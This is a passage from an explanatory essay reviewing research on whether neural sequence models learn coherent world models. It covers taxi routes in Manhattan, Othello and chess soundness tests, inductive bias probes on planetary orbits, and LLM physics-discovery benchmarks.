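For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route lists a starting intersection, a destination and then a compass direction for every move. Some networks learned from the shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides, others from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and others from random walks. The largest networks had 1.5 billion parameters.

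The networks looked impressive at first. On new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network really were the shortest. The structural scores were much lower:

| | Shortest paths | Paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
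| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Share of distinguishing continuations recognised | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The next-turn figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. In the detour test, the tester sometimes replaces the network's turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of the shortest-path network's routes that were valid from 99% to 69%. When the tester replaced 75% of turns with the network's least likely legal turn, the random-walk network's share fell to 51%.

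The compression test takes two routes of equal length that reach the same intersection with the same destination, samples 30 continuations from the network after one route, and checks whether the network accepts them after the other. The test is strict because a single rejected continuation fails the pair. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of rejection, a pair would pass about half the time. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 could therefore come from a network that treats nearly all continuations consistently, or from one that is very inconsistent at half of the intersections.

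Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and ran an algorithm that adds a false street only when a route takes an impossible turn. For the random-walk network, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions or would need flyovers. To check whether scattered errors could produce such a map, they randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. So the network's errors aren't randomly scattered, although this doesn't show that the network contains a false map.

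The same measures separated two networks trained on Othello games. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and the one trained on random games scored 0.98. With 10% random detours, 5% of the championship-trained network's games were valid, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random games include the full set of possible moves, even bad ones that champions would never make.

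Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored 0.21 on compression. It often classified a further statement as possible after one set of clues and impossible after another set that left the same arrangements open. The best of the eight models scored 0.53 on compression.

### Does a low score mean a bad map?

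The threshold is the weakest part of the method. If a network gives a legal turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, the pair fails at a threshold of 1%, though the two forecasts hardly differ. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other thresholds, on a smaller sample. For the random-walk network they found:

| Threshold | Compression score | Share of distinguishing continuations recognised |
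|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The paper concludes that the network is incoherent at every threshold, and none of the thresholds gives a perfect result. But the network looks much less incoherent at 0.01% than at 1%, and nothing about Manhattan makes either threshold the right one.

A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give zero probability to a turn away from the destination, even where the street exists. It would therefore reject many legal continuations and score badly on distinction. For the networks trained on shortest paths, a low score can also mean that they learned their training distribution well, and that this distribution covers only part of what the map allows.

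Test results also depend on how the network is trained. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one, because they found that performance hadn't leveled off after a single pass. An ordinary next-token network then scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% random detours. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which rewards it for keeping a compact summary of the route so far, from which it can calculate the next summary. This network scored 0.71 on compression and produced valid routes 95% of the time with the same rate of detours.

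However, compression and detour scores don't always rise together. One alternative that Teoh and colleagues tested scored only 0.32 on compression but handled detours slightly better than the ordinary network. Training a network to predict several future tokens improved compression in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), but Teoh and colleagues found no improvement.

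The most direct challenge comes from Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026). In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they read the taxi's current intersection from the random-walk network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The network also used this information. When they replaced the code for the current intersection with the code for another one, the network's next move was right for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% with the code for a randomly chosen intersection.

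Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network represents the map accurately but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. The codes for thousands of intersections share a small space and overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens, and the code for another intersection can become dominant. The network may then make a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Many of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes.

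They also argue that much of the compression score reflects how difficult the rest of the ride is. The network failed the test on 94 of the 146 pairs of routes they inspected, but its internal activity showed the correct intersection after both routes in every pair. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still almost always had the right location where the continuations began. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an impossible turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

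This defence covers only the networks trained on random walks. In the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections, so the original verdict on that network holds up well. The random-walk network's good map doesn't cancel its behavioural failure either. Someone following its directions would still meet an impossible turn, and a network that loses track of its position doesn't consistently treat routes to the same intersection alike.

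### An opponent that plays only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a model chooses. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that leaves at least one. They don't test completeness, since no learner can reliably achieve both soundness and completeness from samples alone. One counterexample proves a model is unsound, so the task is to search for one efficiently.

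The 24 chess models had 86 million parameters each and were trained only on lists of moves, without pictures of the board. Three of the six datasets contained random legal games, numbering 500,000, 2 million and 10 million. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish against opponents of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

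Balogh and Jelasity used four training objectives for each dataset. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the model to give every legal option equal probability at each step, so that it wouldn't confuse bad moves with illegal ones. The other two each added a probe to one of these objectives, so that the model also learned to report which piece stood on each square.

In the test, the model plays Black and always chooses its most likely move. White starts from one of 1,000 openings taken from the training games and makes only legal moves, chosen in one of five ways:

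- **Illegal-move search:** White picks the move after which the model gives some illegal reply the highest probability.
- **Board confusion:** White picks the move that causes the largest error in the board read by the probe.
- **Detours:** White picks the move the model considers least likely, as in the taxi study.
- **Random play:** White picks any legal move at random.
- **The model's own preference:** White picks the legal move the model considers most likely.

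None of the 24 models is sound. The illegal-move search was always the strongest opponent, usually by a wide margin. These are the results for four of the models trained on next-token prediction:

| Training games | Legal moves in unseen games | Failures when White plays the model's preferred moves | Failures against the illegal-move search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 41.9% | 99.6% |
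| 2 million random | 99.14% | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 28.7% | a little over 38% |

The model fails if it makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. For the model trained on 10 million random games, illegal moves account for 6.0 points of the 17.2% failure rate and false endings for 9.2. Against the illegal-move search, they account for 44.5 and 50.2 points of the 97.2% failure rate. A small remainder in each case falls outside this breakdown. The share of games that ended in an illegal move against this opponent fell from 84% with the smallest random dataset to 70% and then 45% with the larger ones, so more data helped more than the total failure rates suggest. But some games that stopped at a false ending might have produced an illegal move later.

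### Average success and worst-case success

A model whose moves are 99.86% legal can still fail in 97% of games, partly because small error rates add up. If each move had an independent 0.14% chance of being illegal, 100 moves would have about a 13% chance of including at least one illegal move. That is in the same range as the 17.2% of games that failed when White followed the model's own predictions.

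The rest of the gap comes from how White chooses its moves. The 99.86% is an average over games like those in the training data, where positions that cause the model to fail are rare. The illegal-move search steers towards those positions, and the high failure rate shows that it can reach one from nearly every opening. The average barely reflects this weakness, because a position that comes up once in a million games hardly changes it.

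In this worst case, the rules of chess are fixed and the opponent chooses the positions after training has finished, whereas in minimax risk the opponent chooses the structure itself. The results therefore show that these training runs didn't produce a model with a worst-case guarantee, despite excellent average scores, but they don't show that chess is impossible to learn from games.

The failure rates also don't measure the worst case exactly. The search looks only one reply ahead, so an opponent that searched further might make the model fail more often, and a model that survived all 1,000 games could still be unsound. How much this matters depends on who can choose the inputs. Someone who uses the model to continue ordinary games may care mostly about its average performance, but a good average offers little protection against an opponent who can run the model and search for inputs that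 make it fail.

### Random games and expert games

In Manhattan and Othello, random training data produced more coherent models than expert data. The chess results seem to show the opposite, since the model trained on human games failed against the illegal-move search far less often than any of the models trained on random ones. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model was protected by staying close to familiar games. They therefore started it from random legal openings that weren't in its training data:

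| Opening | Failures against random play | Failures against the illegal-move search |
|---|---|---|
| From the training games | 11% | a little over 38% |
| 10 random moves per player | 24% | 67% |
| 20 random moves per player | 36% | 79% |
| 30 random moves per player | 50% | 86% |

The rules are the same in all four rows, so a model that had learned them in general form should do about equally well in each. Human games give a model good evidence about which moves people choose but much weaker evidence about which moves the rules forbid, because illegal moves and terrible legal ones are both almost absent from the data.

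Measured by total failures, training on all the legal options appears to make this problem worse, although it should solve it. Against random play, the Lichess model trained this way failed in 91% of games, compared with 11% for the one trained on next tokens. Game length partly explains the difference. After the opening, the next-token model's games lasted about 50 moves on average, presumably because it had learned to play well and soon checkmated a random opponent. The model trained on all legal options had learned no strategy, and its games lasted about 132 moves, which gave it far more opportunities to fail.

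Many of its failures came after a game had passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't rely on an abstract board, since the rules don't depend on how many moves have been played. A simpler explanation may be that networks of this type learn a separate code for each place in a sequence, and places beyond the longest training game get no training. A model could track the board correctly up to that point and then fail for this reason alone. Either way, the model's grasp of chess covers only games no longer than those in its training data.

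### A correct board that the model ignores

The probes in these experiments could read the board fairly well. For the largest datasets, a probe added after next-token training identified the contents of about 96% of squares. Probes trained together with the model were almost perfect. But Balogh and Jelasity conclude that, in most of the models, this board has no causal role in the choice of moves. They give four kinds of evidence:

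1. Confusing the probe is a poor way to make the model fail. White succeeded in causing large errors in the probe's board, but this often worked worse than playing at random.
2. Training the model to report the board made almost no difference to its soundness.
3. When White used the board-confusion strategy against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games and the model replied with an illegal move, the probe's board showed that the move was illegal about 86% of the time. The information needed to rule out the move was available inside the network, but the model made the move anyway.
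4. The changes to the network's final layer that would improve the probe's answer are almost perpendicular to those that would improve the next-token forecast. The two tasks seem to use separate parts of that layer.

This is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't prove a model uses the board, but weaker evidence that the models have no working board at all. Two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the probes read only the last layer, where a network may already have converted the position into a choice of move. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues got the best results by changing the position at layer 11 of 48. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the board at earlier layers to see whether the chosen move changed.

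### Does one illegal move refute understanding?

A model that makes even one illegal move is unsound by definition, but people who understand chess also make illegal moves, especially when they play without seeing the board, as these models always do. On a graded account of understanding such as Freeborn's, a model can make occasional errors and still understand a good deal. An error counts more heavily against understanding if the model never learned the rule than if it learned the rule and slipped in applying it.

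Some of the chess results point to gaps in what the models learned. When Balogh and Jelasity let the models choose at random among their four most likely tokens, the illegal-move search still succeeded in 96% of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. The search was designed to exploit a model that always takes its top choice, so its success here suggests that it finds whole regions where the model is unreliable. The most common errors included moving a piece that was blocked or had to stay put because of a check, jumping over other pieces, and castling illegally. Such mistakes can occur because the model tracks the board incorrectly or because it doesn't know the rule, and the outputs alone don't show which.

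The later study traced many of the taxi network's errors to losing track of its position, although its impossible turns and strange reconstructed map had looked like evidence of a missing structure. A behavioural test can show that a model is unreliable and where it fails, but two models may fail in the same way for different reasons.

### Would larger models pass?

The chess models are tiny by current standards, so scale might remove the problem. Training on more games did make the models more robust, but the benefit of size alone is less clear. In the Manhattan tests, a much narrower network trained on random walks avoided impossible turns in 96.7% of difficult rides, compared with 91.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and reached its destination more often after detours. Changing the design didn't help much either. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more chess models of the same size on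 the newer LLaMA architecture, and the illegal-move search succeeded 97.9% of the time against the one trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games.

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested much larger general models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves, and 500 with pieces placed at random. All the models proposed illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. Newer models did better, and GPT-5 improved when it had more time to reason, but most of the comparisons used low reasoning settings. Each model received a full description of the position, so losing track of earlier moves can't explain the illegal moves.

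Tracking the game adds another source of error. In *ChessArena* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model played without seeing the board. About 2% of its answers were illegal moves, and another 7% weren't in a readable format. Neither study had an opponent searching for the model's weak points, so their error rates are closer to the average over ordinary games than to the 97% from the illegal-move search. The two studies also can't isolate what a model learns from samples alone, because developers train these models with reinforcement learning as well.

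## What do tests on new tasks show?

Tests on whole sequences keep a model at its original task of continuing routes or games. Other tests give it a new task to see what it carries over. The usual illustration comes from astronomy. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides. The two accounts predict the planets' positions about equally well, but Keyon Vafa told MIT that Newton added "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

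In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues turn this contrast into a test they call an inductive bias probe. The test treats the pretrained network as a learning procedure and examines how it extrapolates from a little new data. Although it is called a probe, it doesn't read the network's internal activity.

### How the inductive bias probe works

The tester first proposes a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. For the walker, the states are the five squares, and the rule assigns each record of moves to the square where it ends. The test then has four steps:

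1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label a small set of records accordingly, so that records ending on the same square always have the same label.
3. Fine-tune the network on this set, which means training it a little further, and collect its predictions for other records.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels.

Several ways of extending a small dataset may be consistent with the proposed states, so the tester doesn't count correct answers. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner favours some functions over others, and the probe checks whether this one favours functions of the state. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) the state of x. The two measures are

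respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Take three records: RRR, which ends on square 4, and RRRR and RRRRLR, which both end on square 5. One learner assigns labels by the position tracker's count. The other looks only at the last three moves and copies the label of the one example it has with the same ending. For RRR that example ended on square 4, and for RLR on square 2. The predictions are in the order RRR, RRRR, RRRRLR:

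| Labels of squares 2, 4 and 5 | Tracker's predictions | Three-move learner's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The tracker gives RRRR and RRRRLR the same label in all four tasks, so it scores 1 for respecting state. The three-move learner does so in two tasks and scores 0.5. To measure how well each distinguishes states, we compare the label it gives RRR with the labels it gives the other two records in each task. The tracker's labels differ in four of the eight comparisons, for a score of 0.5, and the three-move learner's differ in two, for a score of 0.25. We can't expect the tracker to score above 0.5, because two squares receive the same random label half the time.

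Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The tracker would then get 1 for both, and the three-move learner would get 0 and 0.5. Neither score means much alone, because a learner that always answers 0 respects every state, and one that answers at random distinguishes them all.

Many tasks have numerical answers, so there is also a general version. It measures how well the prediction for one input can be calculated from the prediction for another, across many small datasets:

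Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))].

Here ℓ is a loss and h is a conversion rule from a permitted set. The set may have just one member, the rule that leaves the prediction unchanged. If three tasks produce the predictions 1, 2 and 3 for one input and 1, 2 and 5 for another, the average squared difference is 4/3, so Î is −4/3. Identical predictions would give 0, the highest value.

The tester calculates the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true state and fits the best permitted function of it. If the oracle treats two inputs alike, the network should too. If the network's values match the oracle's over the whole range, its inductive bias is towards the proposed states. The result is an average over tasks that the tester draws, so even a perfect score wouldn't be a worst-case guarantee.

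### Rows of squares and Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on walks of 100 moves along rows of two to five squares, and the same five types on 20 million Othello games. They then fine-tuned each network on 100 datasets of 100 examples. Over 99% of the networks' preferred next moves were legal in both domains. The scores on the new tasks were much lower:

| | Respecting, five squares | Distinguishing, five squares | Respecting, Othello | Distinguishing, Othello |
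|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Scores were high on rows of two or three squares and fell as the rows grew longer. The transformer did worst throughout. The other four model types carry a running summary from step to step, which suits a task that amounts to keeping a count.

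For the Othello test, Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that are all reorderings of one another. Two random games almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so with random games, a network that only recognised reordered moves would have appeared to track the board.

In the last row of the table, the transformer pretrained on 20 million games scores no better on the probe than the same transformer with random parameters. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both versions to report which colour had more tiles, the pretrained version was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the version with random initial parameters. Pretraining evidently taught the transformer something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect.

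Vafa and colleagues argue that their scores predict success on new tasks. They divide the respecting score by one minus the distinguishing score, and report that this ratio correlates with accuracy on three Othello tasks at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but they omit the signs. The correlations calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, five of them pretrained, have those sizes but are negative, so a higher ratio went with worse accuracy. Much of the negative correlation comes from an RNN without pretraining, whose distinguishing score of 0.99 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5. The respecting score alone correlates positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

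The scores also depend on how much data the tester supplies. With 10 examples per Othello task instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting and 0.36 for distinguishing. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Each pair of scores applies to only one dataset size, so comparing networks is safer than interpreting one network's scores on their own.

### Do the networks group inputs by legal moves?

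If the networks don't extrapolate by full state, they may use something coarser, such as the set of legal next moves. Next-token training rewards a network for working out which moves can come next, and on the five-square row these are the same for squares 2, 3 and 4. Vafa and colleagues computed the distinguishing score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones, and the RNN scored 0.52 and 0.80. All five network types scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both domains, and every difference was statistically significant.

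A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the Othello board. It often got squares wrong, but its incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones, so the network had recovered enough of the board to choose a move.

This may also explain the good results on short rows. On a row of two or three squares, every square has its own set of legal moves, so grouping by legal moves is the same as grouping by position. The two groupings first differ on a row of four. The tendency is only partial, though, since on the five-square row the LSTM scored 0.87 even for squares with the same legal moves, which means it mostly distinguished them.

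### Planetary orbits

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next one. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The bins covered 100 astronomical units (100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each was about 2 million kilometres wide.

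On new systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Their squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the last position.

The general probe gave a different result. After fine-tuning on new tasks that were simple functions of the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

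Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between a planet and its star as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 systems. To describe its predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula for each of five random samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

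The task was possible in principle because Vafa and colleagues supplied two known forces for each test orbit. Nobody could calculate the size of the force from the path alone, since a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, but once the two forces are given, only the distance varies. A simple method that looked up the two most similar true states did well enough for the search to find Newton's law in all five samples.

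The result shows that the fine-tuned network doesn't follow Newton's law, but the five formulas don't establish that it contains five other laws. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the network's answers are bad, the best-fitting one can change with every sample. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it contained such laws.

### Three changes that produce forces

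Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to three design choices, each of which they can reverse.

**Tokens.** To a new network, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any two words, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues checked the released orbit network and found that the best straight-line reading of its token codes matched the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions a network can't calculate distances, let alone forces. In a simpler experiment with waves, the error in this learned map followed

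1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many bins therefore need about 14 times as much data.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because a network predicting a long path uses its own outputs as inputs, and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training teaches the network to correct such errors. With a well-chosen noise level, numbers worked better than tokens at every dataset size Liu and colleagues tried, although without noise they could do worse when there was a lot of data.

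**Long context.** Smooth inputs and noise gave good predictions but not accurate forces. For those, Liu and colleagues had to limit the network to the last two positions. Newton's law makes this enough, because two positions give the velocity and the force gives the change in velocity:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. The formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Leaving out the force would make the error about 300 times larger.

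Liu and colleagues trained small probes to read two sets of quantities from the networks' activity, the forces and the parameters of the ellipse:

| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for forces | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Long-range prediction | Worse | Better |

The first network is called Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The networks shifted steadily from Newtonian to Keplerian as the window grew. The Keplerian network predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

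Liu and colleagues got this clean result in a simpler setting than the original. They used one planet and gave every star the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. In the earlier data, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten. A network can't infer that mass from two positions, because a planet at the same place with the same velocity could be orbiting a light star or a heavy one, and its path would bend more sharply around the heavy one. The network would need at least three positions, so the two-position remedy wouldn't work on the earlier data without changes. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the new-task test, so they showed that a network represents forces but not whether it would use them after fine-tuning.

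### Did the test itself erase the physics?

In a second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question the fine-tuning. They trained a transformer of the original size on orbits and estimated the force from its internal activity, without changing the network. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning on forces, the network's own answers had a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.65 when only the last layer was fine-tuned. In the fully fine-tuned network, the neurons that had changed most carried less information about speed and distance than before.

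Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow data, since every star in the fine-tuning set had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system but fits the search for formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew the stars for that test from the full range of masses.

The finding also weakens one claim in the first reply. In the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues write that without the right inductive biases the law is "impossible to learn". Internò and colleagues made none of the three changes and still found a good approximation to the force. However, their best formula contained a 1/r² term plus a remainder, whereas the true law multiplies 1/r² by the masses.

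Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulated supernova, where the original networks had failed to predict the explosion well, energy estimates read from the unchanged networks correlated with the true values at about 0.2 at most. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network the answer.

Both sides can be right, because they evaluate different learning procedures, one that fine-tunes the whole network and one that trains a simple readout on top of it. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model on a few hundred measurements should worry about the result of Vafa and colleagues even if the model represented the physics before fine-tuning. But the result doesn't establish that training on prediction alone failed to produce that representation.

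### Did the samples or the design supply the structure?

Liu and colleagues got two kinds of network from the same orbits, depending only on how much of the past each network could use, so the samples alone weren't enough to produce the force-based version. But a window of two positions doesn't contain the inverse-square law, so the network had to learn from the samples how the pull weakens with distance. The designers chose the short window because they already knew that the immediate past is enough in Newtonian mechanics. A scientist facing an unknown law would have to guess which window to try, and choosing the one with lower prediction error would have led to the wrong one.

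More samples of the same kind couldn't have shown whether the network had learned Newton's gravity or only Kepler's ellipses. Both give the same motion for a planet orbiting a fixed star, just as the row and the ring give the same records. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A network that fitted ellipses would therefore have recovered the calculation that produced its data, but it could still fail a test about forces.

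A Keplerian network does seem to understand something. On Freeborn's account, understanding always concerns a particular property, so the network can understand the shape of orbits without understanding the force that bends them. The difference matters if a passing body knocks a planet onto a different orbit. A network that calculates forces could predict the planet's path again as soon as it has two positions after the knock, whereas a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks will generalise further in this way, but on the ordinary orbits they tested, the Keplerian network did better.

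### How many samples do built-in assumptions save?

An earlier paper, *Exploring the Learning Capabilities of Language Models using LEVERWORLDS* (Wagner, Feder and Abend, 2024), measured how much data such assumptions save. It used a simulated lever with an object on each side. The learner receives some of the masses, distances and sides, and has to give the probability that the lever tips left. One distance is always hidden, so the outcome is uncertain.

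Suppose the left object has mass 2 and distance 3, and the right one has mass 2 and a hidden distance. The lever tips left if the hidden distance is less than 3. In one of the simulated worlds, hidden distances average 2.67 with a standard deviation of 1, so the probability that the lever tips left is about 63% if the distances follow a bell curve. A learner that uses the law of the lever only needs to estimate the distribution of hidden distances, and every sample improves that estimate, whatever the masses are.

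A learner that has no information about the law behind the data must estimate a separate probability for each combination of inputs. Wagner and colleagues calculate that with three inputs of five values each, about 4,000 samples are enough for a small error on all 125 combinations. With eight inputs, the learner needs 12.5 million samples. The learner that had the law did practically as well with eight inputs as with three.

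Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned four language models of the OPT family, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on written descriptions of the lever. All of them learned the task, and the larger ones needed fewer samples, but they needed considerably more samples than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here used products of up to four inputs. Even at the same overall error as logistic regression, they were less reliable at predicting whether the probability rises or falls when one input changes. Wagner and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't strict, since the statistical methods received a table of numbers and the language models had to read text.

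### General language models

A language model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt, which avoids any damage from fine-tuning. Wagner and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o up to 1,000 lever samples in the prompt. The models' probabilities were off by 21 and 24 percentage points on average.

Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet around a sun and gave the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. In one example, the number at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212. Under an inverse-square law, the number at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), must be 0.0212 divided by its squared distance, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Newton's law was surely in the training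 data of all three models, yet most of their answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to those answers weren't Newton's.

Testing a model by prompting may lead to a different conclusion than testing it by fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages and finds that they produce similar inductive biases, but that the similarity often shrinks as the number of examples grows.

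Newer models have faced harder tests, in which they choose their own experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar forces, some involving invisible particles or extra dimensions. A model passes a world if the law it proposes predicts new paths with less than 10% error and another language model scores its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of worlds with one attempt and 50% with five, while GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. Both struggled most where the law involved something hidden.

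Here too, better predictions did not always come with better explanations. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations. As GPT-5.5 ran more experiments, its predictions kept improving, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then adjusting the numbers in it.

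The most demanding test gives the models no task. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated room of balls and boxes where one physical law was different, and let them explore without any hint of the change. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for a law and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. When it fell short, it was usually because the law it reported was incomplete. In one run it correctly reported that two red balls attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support.

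These results measure how well a model discovers a structure by experimenting, which is a different ability from learning it from samples it is passively given. A model may track the state that a law governs even if it fails to state the law. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states, and could read the probability of each hidden state at each step from the models' activity.

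## What does inspecting a model's internals show?

To read hidden states from a language model's activity, as Balcells and colleagues did, researchers train a probe. When a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A researcher runs the network on many sequences, saves the activations h from one layer, and labels each list with the fact they want to read, such as the walker's square. A linear probe then gives each possible answer k the score

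s_k = w_k · h + b_k,

which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The answer with the highest score wins. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constants b, never the network, and the researcher checks the probe on new sequences.

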